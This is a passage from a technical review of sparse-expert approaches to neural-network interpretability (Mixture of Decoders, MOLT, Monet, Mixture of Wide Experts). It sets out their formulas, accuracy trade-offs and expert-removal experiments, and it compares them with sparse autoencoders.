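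The sparse structure could also reflect words more than concepts. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a student with 100,000 experts could give each token two experts of its own. Middle-layer activations still carry a lot of information about the current token, and Liu and colleagues found that a language model with a fixed random expert for each word beats one with an ordinary learned router. A student that relied on token identity would pass the Gaussian control, because a Gaussian distribution has no clusters for individual tokens.

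The best students also have a shared expert, which the theorem does not require. This expert runs on every token and contains half of their active neurons. Boix-Adsera suggests that it makes training easier, since a student with only routed experts could in principle do at least as well.

The compressed routers' results are also unexpected, because they generally did much better on real inputs than full routers. A router should benefit from all 512 dimensions when telling apart thousands of nearly perpendicular entries, since random directions overlap about twice as much when compressed to 128. The compressed routers may only be easier to train, but they may also be detecting something coarser than individual dictionary entries.

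If the proof describes what the students learn, each expert's input direction should match an entry of an SAE trained on the same inputs, and its output direction should match the layer's response to that entry. The experiments don't include this simple comparison. They also don't measure prediction loss with a student put back into the language model, or test whether people can understand what the experts respond to.

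The results are still useful for understanding transcoders. The theorem gives a reason to expect that a wide, sparse layer can imitate a dense one, and the control shows that this depends on the activations, not just on the sparse layer's width.

### Mixture of Decoders

Single-neuron experts and transcoder entries are also limited by having one fixed output direction each. With 32 active entries in GPT-2 small, a transcoder's output for each token combines only 32 directions in a 768-dimensional space. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* that this is why transcoders approximate dense layers poorly when few entries are active. In their alternative, Mixture of Decoders (MxD), each unit is a whole linear map.

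An MxD layer starts like the dense layer it replaces. It computes hidden activations $z = \sigma(W_1 x)$, with the same width and the same activation function as the original, and all of them are available for every token. A router separately computes coefficients $a = \mathrm{TopK}(W_r x)$ for $N$ experts. Each expert is a version of the dense layer's second matrix, often called the decoder:

$$\mathrm{MxD}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\,W_n z$$

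Stored in full, these matrices would be far too large. For Llama-3.2-3B, the hidden layer has 8,192 neurons and the output has 3,072 numbers, so 86,015 experts would take 2.16 trillion weights for one layer. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by giving all experts one shared matrix $D$ and each expert only a vector $c_n$ of scaling factors:

$$W_n = \mathrm{diag}(c_n)\,D$$

Expert $n$ multiplies each output coordinate of $D$ by the corresponding number in $c_n$. The complete layer has 604 million weights, the same number as a transcoder with 98,304 entries.

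The factorisation also simplifies the calculation. Since every expert uses $D$, the layer can apply it once and combine the scaling factors separately:

$$\mathrm{MxD}(x) = \Big(\sum_{n} a_n c_n\Big) \odot (Dz)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Suppose that $Dz = (2, -1, 3)$ and that two experts are active with coefficients 0.6 and 0.4. If their scaling vectors are $(1, 0.5, 2)$ and $(-1, 2, 0.5)$, the combined factors are $(0.2, 1.1, 1.4)$ and the output is $(0.4, -1.1, 4.2)$. A transcoder adds up fixed vectors, whereas an MxD uses its fixed vectors to rescale the output of a dense layer.

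Each expert has the same rank as $D$ if none of its scaling factors is zero, so its outputs can span as many dimensions as those of $D$. Dividing each coordinate by its factor undoes the scaling, so no dimensions are lost. In the trained layers, the experts' average rank was 99% of the maximum on all four models tested.

Although the experts are full rank, they don't differ much from one another, because they all apply the same matrix and vary only in how they stretch, shrink or flip its output coordinates. These are coordinates of the residual stream, so a rotation of the stream that left the language model's behaviour unchanged would still change the set of possible MxD approximations. There is therefore no particular reason to expect an individual scaling factor to be meaningful.

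### Accuracy and where it comes from

Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 sparse layers on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using 480 million tokens of web text. They matched the MxDs and transcoders by number of weights. On GPT-2 small, for example, the MxD had 21,490 experts and the transcoder had 24,576 entries. They also trained skip transcoders, which add a dense linear map directly from the layer's input to its output.

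Replacing the original layer with an MxD raised the language model's prediction loss by less than replacing it with either kind of transcoder, at every number of active units. The advantage was largest when few units were active, where the MxD's reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. The MxD's own performance stayed about the same at every sparsity level.

The ranking was the same on the much larger Gemma 2 27B, although the models were only partly trained. With 32 active units, the normalised error after 50,000 training steps was 0.119 for the transcoder, 0.093 for the skip transcoder and 0.069 for the MxD. The MxD also had the lowest error after 10,000 steps, when the corresponding figures were 0.147, 0.128 and 0.098.

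Oldfield and colleagues also had GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M continue 512 text snippets, once with the original layer and once with each replacement. MxDs preserved the original continuation far more often than the other replacements did. The paper prints the opening words of 16 continuations. The MxD's opening is identical to the original in 11 of them, the transcoder's in 3 and the skip transcoder's in 2.

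An accurate replacement is only useful for interpretability if its parts are simpler than the original layer, and the MxD's advantage in simplicity is harder to assess. An MxD could reproduce the original layer exactly without decomposing it, by copying the layer's two matrices and keeping one expert permanently on, with a coefficient of 1 and all its scaling factors equal to 1. The error would be zero at any sparsity, and the other experts would be unused.

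Trained MxDs learn on their own to use one shared expert for every token. Oldfield and colleagues see this as a benefit because it leaves the other active experts free to handle what is particular to each token. They also ask whether the shared expert is just relearning the original decoder. Varying the number of active experts at random during training, for instance between 16 and 48 instead of always 32, can prevent a shared expert from forming and raises the error only slightly. With or without a shared expert, all experts still share the dense hidden layer and the dense matrix $D$.

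Several of the paper's own results suggest that this dense part accounts for much of the accuracy:

- Using the original model's GELU activation function instead of ReLU cut the error by as much as half.
- For Llama-3.2-3B, copying the original's gated hidden layer reduced the error almost tenfold compared with an ordinary hidden layer.
- Low-rank experts did worse than full-rank ones, but still far better than transcoders, and they too used a dense hidden layer.

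The last result means that full rank can explain only part of the gap. The drop in error from the same layer with only the shared expert to the full MxD would measure what the specialised experts contribute.

L0 is also misleading here. What a transcoder with 32 active entries adds to the residual stream depends on just those 32 numbers. The output of an MxD with 32 active experts on GPT-2 small depends on 32 coefficients and 3,072 hidden activations. The two layers have the same L0, but a full account of the MxD's output would have to explain many more numbers.

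### Probing and steering

Oldfield and colleagues used 24 classification tasks from SAEBench to test whether the experts respond to recognisable concepts. The tasks covered news topics, programming languages, European languages, review sentiment and professions. For each task, they picked the 100 units whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, trained a separate classifier on each unit, and kept the best F1 score. MxD experts did about as well as transcoder entries, and on news topics they did better than the entries of a TopK SAE. On 10 harder tasks about people's surnames, such as predicting the person's occupation, the experts were slightly worse on average.

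These tests concern only when a unit is active. They use the router's scores before TopK, and each score measures a single direction in the layer's input, like the encoder row of a transcoder entry, so it's unsurprising that the two perform similarly. The scores would be the same even if what the experts computed were incomprehensible.

The steering test involves the experts' outputs. For a transcoder entry, Oldfield and colleagues added 100 times its fixed direction to the layer's output. For an MxD expert, they added 100 times $W_n z$, which changes from token to token. They steered with 100 units of each kind, generating 10 texts of 32 tokens per unit from the prompt "Let's talk about". Two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, then rated how clearly each unit's 10 texts shared a theme and how fluent they were. MxDs had a similar trade-off between theme and fluency to the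 other methods.

This is moderate evidence that experts have consistent effects. The same multiplier can produce different strengths because the vectors it multiplies have different lengths, so it's better to compare the trade-off between the two ratings than either rating alone. The raters also looked for any shared theme or linguistic pattern, but didn't check whether it matched the inputs that activate the expert. An expert that responds to Spanish text but pushes the output toward sports could still score well.

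### A direction or a linear map

Researchers at Anthropic developed a similar method at about the same time. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, call it MOLT and describe it as preliminary. It has no shared matrix and no dense hidden layer. Each unit $t$, called a transform, multiplies the layer's input by its own low-rank matrix:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\;U_t V_t\,x$$

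The activation function $\phi$ is zero for most transforms on any given input. The matrix $V_t$ compresses the input to between 32 and 512 numbers, and $U_t$ expands these back to the full width.

Lindsey and colleagues' reason for using maps comes from arithmetic. Transcoders trained on a language model had learned addition as a lookup table, with separate entries for individual facts, such as that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Other research suggests models represent numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can do the calculation. A dictionary of fixed directions breaks such a transformation into many small cases, and Lindsey and colleagues think covering everything a model computes this way would take an astronomical number of entries.

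On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower error at the same L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The largest of these transcoders had about 10 million entries. MOLTs also responded more like the original layer to small changes in the input. When the input changes slightly, the output of a transcoder with 32 active entries can change in at most 32 independent directions, while a single active transform can have rank 512 and so allow up to 512.

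As with MxDs, comparing at equal L0 favours the transforms. Their average rank is about 83, so each has roughly as many weights as 83 transcoder entries. The comparison holds the total number of weights fixed, but one active transform carries much more information than one active entry.

For a layer as wide as GPT-2 small's, the units compare as follows:

| Unit | What it adds when active | Weights of its own |
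|---|---|---|
| Transcoder entry | A multiple of one fixed direction | 1,536 |
| Single-neuron expert | A multiple of one fixed direction | 2,304 |
| MxD expert | The shared dense output, rescaled by a fixed vector | 1,536 |
| MOLT transform of rank 32 | A vector in a fixed 32-dimensional space | 49,920 |

It is equally easy in all four cases to study when a unit is active, because one can collect the passages where it fires. Lindsey and colleagues found that the activation conditions of transforms were about as interpretable as those of transcoder features. For example, one high-rank transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text.

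A transcoder entry has the same output direction every time it is active, so a researcher can look up which words it makes more likely or which later entries it activates. The output of a map depends on its input, so a researcher has to describe the map by stating which input features it turns into which output features.

Lindsey and colleagues tried to do this by training SAEs before and after the layer and looking for the pairs of entries that each transform connects most strongly. The results were hard to interpret, probably because many strong connections in the weights come from interference and have no effect on real text. Tracing the connections on particular prompts worked better and revealed some interpretable computations. In other cases, the transform added little to the explanation, as when a "France" transform connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

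They therefore intend transforms to complement SAEs. The SAE entries describe what the model represents, and the transforms describe how one layer changes it. A researcher who replaces dense layers with these experts still needs a dictionary to interpret them.

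## Monet: 262,144 experts in each layer

The methods in the previous section all start from a finished dense layer. Monet instead gives a language model a very large set of small experts in every layer from the start of training. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, describe this as sparse dictionary learning built into pretraining. They reason that if neurons are polysemantic because of superposition, a layer with hundreds of thousands of units might have room for one feature per unit, as long as only a few are active at once. Monet learns by predicting the next token, not by reconstructing activations, so "dictionary learning" here refers to the large set of sparsely active units.

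Park and colleagues criticize SAEs for reconstruction error and for damage to the model's performance. Researchers fit an SAE after the language model is finished, on different data, so it can miss features that matter to the model, and its errors grow as they pass through later layers. People who steer a model with SAE features often don't check how the change affects its other abilities. A model that computes with its dictionary directly has no reconstruction error, and Park and colleagues say researchers can remove its experts without harming general performance.

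### PEER's one-neuron experts

The closest earlier design is PEER, whose one-neuron experts each write along a single fixed direction, like dictionary entries. With a million experts, an ordinary router would need to compute a million scores per token. PEER avoids this with product keys, a search method that arranges the experts in a square grid. The layer computes a query vector from the input and splits it into two halves. It uses one half to score the rows and the other to score the columns, then adds each expert's row and column scores to get that expert's score.

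Suppose a 3-by-3 grid has row scores of 5, 2 and 1 and column scores of 4, 3 and 0, and the layer must select the best two experts. It keeps the best two rows and the best two columns, which leaves four candidates with scores of 9, 8, 6 and 5, and selects those scoring 9 and 8. No expert in the third row can be in the top two, because the two experts above it in the same column score higher. The same argument works for any $k$, so the search always finds the best $k$ experts.

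With 1,048,576 experts, the layer scores 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, then compares $k^2$ candidates. PEER does this with eight separate queries, called heads, each picking 16 experts. He found that, at equal training compute, PEER had a lower perplexity on the web text used for training than either a dense model or a model with large experts. At the larger of two compute budgets, PEER reached 16.45, compared with 17.12 for a model with 128 large experts and 18.31 for a dense model. These models have a PEER layer only in the middle block, so PEER doesn't make their other feed-forward layers easier to interpret.

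Extending PEER to every layer would require a lot of memory. In a model with $d = 2048$, each expert has 4,096 weights, so a million experts have 4.3 billion. Park and colleagues calculate that a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would need another 103 billion parameters for its experts.

### Building experts from halves

Monet saves memory by storing halves of experts and combining them. In the horizontal version, an input half contains the weights into an expert's neurons, and an output half contains the weights out of them. Expert $(i, j)$ joins input half $i$ to output half $j$:

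$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

where $b_i$ and $c_j$ are learned offsets. With 512 halves of each kind, there are $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ combinations.

In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each half has 16 neurons, so the 512 input halves have 8,192 neurons in total. That is four times the model's width of 2,048, the usual ratio for a dense feed-forward layer. All the halves together contain about 35 million weights, whereas storing 262,144 experts of this size separately would require 17 billion.

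Routing works as follows:

1. Each of eight heads scores all the input halves and, separately, all the output halves.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring halves of each kind and turns each set of scores into weights that sum to one. To avoid sorting, the layer uses batch statistics to estimate how high a score must be to make the cut.
3. The weight of expert $(i, j)$ is the product of its two halves' weights, $g_{hi}\,g'_{hj}$ for head $h$.
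4. The layer adds up the weighted outputs of all the selected combinations, over all heads.

PEER would pick the best $k$ of the $k^2$ candidates at this point, but Monet uses all of them. In a LessWrong post explaining Monet, Caleb Maresca points out that this restricts which combinations of experts a head can select. To activate experts (3, 7) and (5, 9), a head has to select input halves 3 and 5 and output halves 7 and 9, which also activates (3, 9) and (5, 7). With equal weights, each of the four gets 0.25. Two heads could select (3, 7) and (5, 9) separately, which is why Monet has several heads.

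Monet also reuses one router's choices for four layers in a row. The 24 layers of the 1.4-billion-parameter model therefore have only six sets of routing choices, and expert (3, 7) in one layer is always active together with expert (3, 7) in the other three. These four experts have different weights, but they can't be distinguished by when they are active.

Two small penalties shape the routing. The uniformity loss is lowest when all halves get equal use on average, like the load-balancing losses described earlier. The ambiguity loss is one minus the largest weight in each set, averaged over heads, and it encourages each head to concentrate its weight on one input half and one output half. At the chosen setting, the ambiguity was 0.497, so the highest-weighted half received about 50% of the weight on average. If that holds for both kinds of half, a head's highest-weighted expert gets only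 about a quarter of its weight. A fivefold stronger penalty lowered the ambiguity to 0.260, while the average benchmark score fell from 0.510 to 0.502, so routing could probably be more concentrated with little loss in benchmark performance.

### How many entries the layer has

One can check the count of 262,144 by reordering the sum. Let $a_i = \sigma(U_i x + b_i)$ be the 16 activations from input half $i$. Since the weights $g_{hi}$ sum to one, the contribution of head $h$ is

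$$\sum_{i,j} g_{hi}\,g'_{hj}\,(V_j a_i + c_j) = \sum_j g'_{hj}\,(V_j s_h + c_j), \qquad s_h = \sum_i g_{hi}\,a_i$$

Adding the heads and collecting everything that uses the same output half gives

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{512} V_j \Big(\sum_h g'_{hj}\,s_h\Big) + \sum_{j=1}^{512} c_j \sum_h g'_{hj}$$

Park and colleagues use this reordering to make the layer efficient, but it also shows which outputs the experts can produce. Each $V_j$ has 16 columns. The 512 experts that share output half $j$ can only produce combinations of those 16 columns, plus the fixed offset $c_j$. The whole layer therefore has 8,192 columns and 512 offsets, or 8,704 fixed directions. A dictionary with 262,144 independent entries would have about thirty times as many. Monet has about as many output directions as the dense layer it replaces.

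In this formula, the vector $s_h$ doesn't depend on $j$, so every output half that a head selects receives the same 16 numbers, scaled by a different weight. This creates a bottleneck, because apart from the routing weights, eight heads together pass on only 128 numbers per token. This fits Maresca's description of the horizontal version as an ordinary feed-forward layer with sparse activations and a reshuffled hidden layer.

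The combinations still compute different functions. For example, an input half that detects cities could be paired with an output half that writes their countries in one expert, and with an output half that writes their languages in another. But if the halves have stable meanings, a list of 1,024 halves would explain the layer more briefly than a list of 262,144 pairs. If they don't, it is unclear why the pairs should have simple meanings.

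The vertical version divides the experts differently. Each half has eight of the 16 neurons and produces half of the output coordinates, using the neurons of both halves. When the weights for the partner sum to one, part of the formula loses its dependence on the partner altogether:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{512} \Big(\sum_h g_{hi}\Big)\,V^{11}_i\,\sigma(U^1_i x + b^{11}_i)$$

This term is an ordinary expert layer with 512 experts of eight neurons each. A matching term does the same for the other kind of half, and only the two remaining terms combine neurons from one half with output weights from the other. The vertical version is therefore closer to a standard expert layer with 1,024 small experts than the name given to the pairs suggests. It also predicts better than the horizontal version. Park and colleagues' removal experiments appear to use the vertical version, since the benchmark scores before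 removal match those of the vertical 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The number of active experts depends on the token. In an example from the released code, DMIS Lab's *Monet* (2024) counts the experts with a total weight above 0.01 for each token in "City and County of San Francisco". The counts are 11 for "of", 16 for "and" and 102 for "County". They resemble the L0 of an SAE, but the experts counted are pairs, which can't be switched on independently.

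### Performance against dense models

Park and colleagues trained Monet and dense models with the LLaMA architecture on the same 100 billion tokens. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) or five (five-shot), was as follows:

| Parameters (dense / Monet) | Prompt | Dense | Monet, horizontal | Monet, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | Zero-shot | 0.463 | 0.446 | 0.453 |
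| 1.3B / 1.4B | Zero-shot | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.478 |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | Zero-shot | 0.520 | 0.503 | 0.511 |
| 770M / 850M | Five-shot | 0.492 | 0.466 | 0.485 |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | Five-shot | 0.518 | 0.487 | 0.510 |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | Five-shot | 0.567 | 0.535 | 0.550 |

The dense model has the best average in every row, even though Monet has slightly more parameters. The vertical version's average is 0.006 to 0.017 lower, which is a small loss if its experts really are easier to understand.

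Monet computes all 8,192 neurons for every token and then multiplies most of them by zero, because sending tokens to so many tiny experts separately would be inefficient. It therefore doesn't save computation the way other expert layers do. With routing shared across four layers, the 1.4-billion-parameter model needs about 8% more arithmetic than the dense one. Giving each layer its own router would raise the extra arithmetic to 29% and the benchmark average only from 0.510 to 0.511.

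### What happens when SAEs replace the activations

To support their complaint about SAEs, Park and colleagues ran the same zero-shot benchmarks on Gemma 2 2B with SAE reconstructions in place of its activations. The average score fell from 0.571 to 0.473 with SAEs on the feed-forward outputs, and to 0.337 with SAEs on the residual stream. In the second case, accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, was 25.4%, about the same as guessing.

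The paper doesn't give the number of layers with SAEs in place, and that number makes a large difference. It could have been all of them, because the SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a suite that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained on every layer of this model.

The size of the drop suggests that Park and colleagues replaced many layers, perhaps all. In Yang and colleagues' test, a single SAE made GPT-2 small clearly worse at predicting text, but still far better than guessing. With an SAE on the residual stream after every layer, each one would receive the errors of all the earlier ones, and no information could bypass them. SAEs on feed-forward outputs leave the rest of the residual stream intact, which would explain why they did less damage.

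If every layer was replaced, the experiment is a fair test of whether a suite of SAEs can substitute for the whole model. Monet passes that test automatically because its experts are part of the model itself. But most uses of SAEs don't require replacing the model's activations. Someone monitoring a model can read the dictionary entries without changing the activations, and someone steering it can add a direction to the real activation without inserting the reconstruction. Neither use introduces reconstruction loss.

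Gemma 2 2B with SAEs on its feed-forward outputs scored 0.473, close to the 0.478 of the 1.4-billion-parameter vertical Monet. Without the SAEs, Gemma scored well above even the largest Monet, though it had trained on 20 times as many tokens.

### What individual experts respond to

Park and colleagues show the tokens with the highest routing weights for selected experts. One expert responds to US states, including abbreviations such as "Va.", and another to chemical formulas. Two experts respond to the letters "Bay", one mostly in "Bayesian" and the other in "Bay Area", which suggests that they respond to context as well as spelling.

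Other published examples look less monosemantic. The "Bay Area" expert also responds to "Water" in the names of water authorities in San Diego and Florida. An expert labelled as biology responds to "tort" in "tortoiseshell", "tortured" and "tortilla", and to "cout" in "couture", so "word fragments" would be a better label for it.

Maresca notes that the paper gives no measure of how many experts have a clear meaning, so readers can't tell whether the good examples are typical. Park and colleagues list quantitative automated interpretability as an open question. They asked a chat version of Monet to describe its own experts, but report only examples.

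### Removing a subject

In more systematic removal experiments, Park and colleagues sorted MMLU's questions into 14 domains and assigned an expert to a domain if its routing probability for that domain was at least twice that for any other. About 32% of experts received a label, an average of 2.2% per domain. They then switched off one domain's experts at a time.

Removing individual experts requires giving up the efficient formula. One of Monet's authors told Maresca that they expand the weights for all 262,144 pairs, mask the chosen ones and compute the rest in full. They can therefore remove expert (3, 7) without removing everything else that uses input half 3 or output half 7, but the edited model needs more memory and computation.

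For comparison, they suppressed domain-specific neurons in the dense LLaMA model and SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. They also tested OLMoE, an ordinary expert model. None of its experts met the twofold threshold, so they removed the most activated expert for each domain. Averaged over the 14 removals, accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | In the removed domain | In the other domains |
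|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4B | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Dense LLaMA, 1.3B | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B with SAE, compared with the original model | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B with SAE, compared with the SAE in place | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Monet has the most selective effect, but the effect is small. Removing biology experts lowered biology accuracy from 40.5% to 35.8%, which is still well above chance. Accuracy started at 25.3% in mathematics and 29.6% in chemistry, so there was little measurable knowledge of either to remove. Engineering has only 145 questions, so its drop of 4.1 points is a difference of six questions.

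The choice of baseline matters for the Gemma rows. Park and colleagues compare the edited model with Gemma running without an SAE, and attribute the broad decline to incomplete reconstruction. Their full results confirm this, since nearly all of the decline was present before they suppressed any features. Suppressing the features had almost no further effect, even in the target domain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the side effects of removing SAE features, because suppressing the chosen features didn't remove the knowledge.

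Maresca suspects that Gemma did poorly in this experiment because its activations passed through the SAEs of every layer. A commenter on his post agreed that the reconstructions caused the poor results, having seen a similar drop in their own experiment. But inserting the SAE lowered average accuracy across the MMLU domains by only about four points here, whereas SAEs on feed-forward outputs lowered MMLU accuracy by nearly 11 points in the earlier benchmark test. The removal experiment used wider dictionaries, with 262,000 features instead of 65,000, but may also have inserted them in fewer places.

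The dense model also lost a larger share, an average of 6% of its neurons per domain, while Monet lost 2.2% of its experts. Removing equal shares and adding a control that removes random experts would show more clearly how much of the selectivity comes from specialisation.

### Removing a programming language

The effects are much larger in CodeMonet, a version trained on code. Park and colleagues used the same twofold rule to label experts for six programming languages. They scored the model by pass@100, the estimated share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests.

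| Language removed | Score before | Score after | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 31.6% | 1.1% | −1.1 |
| C++ | 27.4% | 12.2% | −1.8 |
| Java | 28.7% | 8.4% | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 30.4% | 21.3% | −1.4 |
| Lua | 17.0% | 1.2% | −0.6 |
| PHP | 28.2% | 1.6% | −1.1 |

The model gets 100 attempts at each problem, so scores near 1% are strong evidence that it has lost the ability to complete these tasks. The side effects are small on average, though removing the Java experts lowered the Python score by 5.3 points. Removing more experts didn't reliably cause a larger drop. JavaScript had the most experts removed, at 175,082, but its score fell the least, while removing 48,621 Lua experts reduced the Lua score to nearly zero.

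The published outputs suggest that the model lost something narrower than knowledge of programming. When asked to complete a Python function that returns the length of a string, the edited model wrote a C-style main function. For another Python problem, it wrote a shell script that starts a web server. The removed experts may have detected that the text was Python or helped produce Python syntax, and losing either ability would make the model fail the tests. Asking the model questions about Python in English would be a better test of its knowledge.

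The commenter who had tried inserting SAE reconstructions had also worked on removing knowledge from models. They called the MMLU results moderately promising, though slightly rushed, and the programming results very strong compared with their own earlier attempt.

### Removing toxic language

To reduce toxicity, Park and colleagues removed every expert whose routing weight correlated with the toxicity of the text above some threshold. They then generated 25 continuations for each of about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to elicit offensive text. Removing 4.1% of experts lowered the share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 92.6% to 76.8%, and the average benchmark score stayed at 0.478. Removing 14.4% lowered the share to 56.4%, but the benchmark average fell to 0.467.

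On a second test, ToxiGen, removing 5.4% of experts lowered a classifier's hate score from 0.642 to 0.504 and the benchmark average to 0.473. Removing 15% lowered the hate score to 0.430 and the benchmark average to 0.455. Both tests have a useful middle range, but even the larger removals leave a lot of toxic output.

The example experts correlate only moderately with toxicity, at 0.32 to 0.35. One responds to "damn", including in "pretty damn good". Another responds to "idiot" but also to the first letters of "idolatries", and a third responds to words for diseases and infections in ordinary health advice. Removing experts like these also removes harmless language, and toxicity may fall partly because the model words the same thought differently. In one example, the edited model replaced most of an insult with asterisks, and the passage's toxicity score fell from 0.77 to 0.48.

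### Later evidence on Monet's premise

Results on ordinary expert models give some support to the idea that sparse routing makes units less polysemantic. Herbst and colleagues found that a classifier using a single expert neuron often detected a concept nearly as well as one using many, while in dense models classifiers did much worse with one neuron. The difference grew as routing became sparser. But these models have far fewer experts than Monet and don't build them from shared halves, so we can't tell from them whether combining halves helps.

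Monet scored low in Yang and colleagues' chess experiments, which is direct evidence that more experts don't always give clearer units. However, the scores come from one small-scale comparison by a competing team.

*Interpretable by Construction* has since built on both PEER and Monet, with models of fewer than a billion parameters trained for less than a day on one or two GPUs. Pools of experts in these models specialised, without any labels, in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations. The work has not yet shown that single experts are monosemantic, or that what an expert computes explains its effect on the model's behaviour.

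## Mixture of Wide Experts: native coordinates compared with a sparse autoencoder

Monet changes how a layer builds its experts, while *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary experts and an ordinary router but restricts which output coordinates each expert can change. A standard expert layer adds up full-width outputs from the selected experts, so two experts can handle unrelated concepts and still change the same coordinates. In a Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) layer, each selected expert reads the whole input but writes only to its own output coordinates, which no other expert in that layer can change.

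The paper also trains SAEs on these layers' outputs and scores the SAE entries and the layers' own coordinates by the same procedure. This makes the comparison more closely controlled than any in the earlier sections.

### One output coordinate for each expert

The layer divides its $d$ output coordinates into $N$ slices, $S_1$ to $S_N$, that do not overlap. The router selects a set $\mathcal{T}$ of $k$ experts in the usual way, but applies the softmax to their scores alone, so that their weights $p_e(x)$ sum to one. The output on slice $S_e$ is then

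$$y_{S_e} = \begin{cases} p_e(x)\,u_e(x) & \text{if } e \in \mathcal{T} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$, a small gated network.

Suppose the output has four coordinates and the router picks two experts, each with a weight of 0.5. In a standard layer, they might return (2, 4, 2, 0) and (−2, 2, 0, 4). The output is (0, 3, 1, 2), and the first coordinate is zero only because the two contributions cancel. In a MoWE layer with one coordinate per expert, the first and third experts might return 2 and −1. The output is (1, 0, −0.5, 0), and each nonzero number comes from a single known expert.

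The final language models have 768 coordinates and 768 experts per layer, and 38 of those experts run for each token. Each expert turns the 768 input numbers into eight hidden activations, and those into one number. If we treat the layer as a dictionary, its directions are perpendicular and it has only as many entries as its output has dimensions, whereas superposition would require more entries than dimensions.

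The restriction also makes the coordinates special in a way they are not in an ordinary residual stream. A MoWE layer switches each coordinate on and off separately, and rotating the stream would destroy that separation. The separation applies only to what one layer adds, since attention and later layers can still combine coordinates. Coordinate 402 also receives its values from a different expert in every layer.

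With so many tiny experts, routing is expensive. Scoring 768 experts takes 589,824 multiplications per layer, while running the selected 38 takes about 467,000.

### A task with 32 known causes

Mankash and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data, where they knew what the model had to represent. In each example, one of 32 hidden causes turns on 18 of the 256 observation bits with probability 0.85 each, and eight of the 128 target bits with probability 0.95 each. All other bits are on with probability 0.02. The model receives only the observation and has to predict the target, so it must infer the cause.

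The experiment covers a dense model, a standard expert model and a MoWE model, each trained twice. The residual stream has 128 coordinates. The two routed models each have 32 experts and run four of them, and each MoWE expert has four coordinates of its own.

All three models predicted the full target correctly about 6% of the time. This is the best possible rate, because a predictor that knew the cause would get all 128 bits right with probability $0.95^8 \times 0.98^{120}$, or 5.9%. Differences in task performance therefore can't explain differences in what the models represent.

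The two routers also learned the causes about equally well. Knowing which experts ran gives 2.97 nats of information about the cause in the standard model and 3.01 in MoWE. Identifying one of 32 equally likely causes takes $\ln 32$, or 3.47 nats.

To see where the models store this information, Mankash and colleagues measured how strongly each coordinate correlates with each cause, then scaled each coordinate's 32 values to sum to one. A coordinate's purity is the largest of these shares, and its effective number of causes is the exponential of their entropy. A coordinate that correlates equally with four causes and no others has a purity of 0.25 and four effective causes.

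MoWE's coordinates and four-coordinate slices had higher purity and fewer effective causes than those of the other two models. Setting one slice to zero harmed predictions for a narrower set of causes in MoWE than in the standard expert model. Both routed models separate the causes when choosing experts, but only MoWE keeps them separate in the output.

Part of this result follows from the design. If the router picks experts by cause and each expert writes to a private slice, the slices must carry information about particular causes. The rest was less certain in advance, because a dense encoder first writes to all 128 coordinates, and the four layers have separate routers that could have assigned the same slice to different causes.

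A related experiment, with 16 clusters of features and 16 experts, tested how load balancing affects this match. A model trained without a load-balancing loss reconstructed its inputs well, but its routing carried only 0.009 nats of information about the cluster. Adding the loss with a weight of 0.0001 raised this to 1.56 nats, while a weight of 0.05 gave only 0.31 nats. A little balancing therefore helped experts match concepts, although strong balancing works against this, as one would expect.

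### What the restriction costs in prediction

The main experiments use 19-layer models trained on 10 billion tokens, half science and half source code. Mankash and colleagues trained each architecture twice and averaged the prediction loss on held-out text:

| Model | Parameters | Multiplications per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 133.2 million | 2.452 |
| MoWE | 274.2 million | 133.4 million | 2.417 |
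| Standard experts | 363.7 million | 137.8 million | 2.220 |

At nearly equal compute, MoWE's loss is 0.035 lower than the dense model's, which means 3% lower perplexity. Both MoWE runs had lower loss than either dense run. MoWE also runs at 97.7% of the dense model's speed on an Nvidia A6000 GPU, so the compute saving holds in practice.

Standard experts reach a loss 0.197 lower than MoWE's, which corresponds to an 18% lower perplexity. They use 3.3% more compute and 33% more parameters, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, confining each expert to one coordinate loses about 85% of the improvement that standard experts make over the dense model.

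MoWE's small lead over the dense model appears only late in training. In the two runs the paper plots, the dense model was ahead for the first 5.5 billion tokens. In a 10-layer pilot that stopped at 5 billion tokens, the dense model finished with a loss of 2.891, against 2.961 for MoWE. A second dense model in the pilot, with as many parameters as MoWE and about twice its compute per token, reached 2.828 after half as many tokens.

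Matching compute also gives the dense baseline feed-forward layers of only 455 neurons, whereas a typical layer at this width would have 3,072. All 768 output coordinates are combinations of those 455 activations, so they can't all vary independently. This could make them harder to tell apart in the interpretability tests.

### The specificity score

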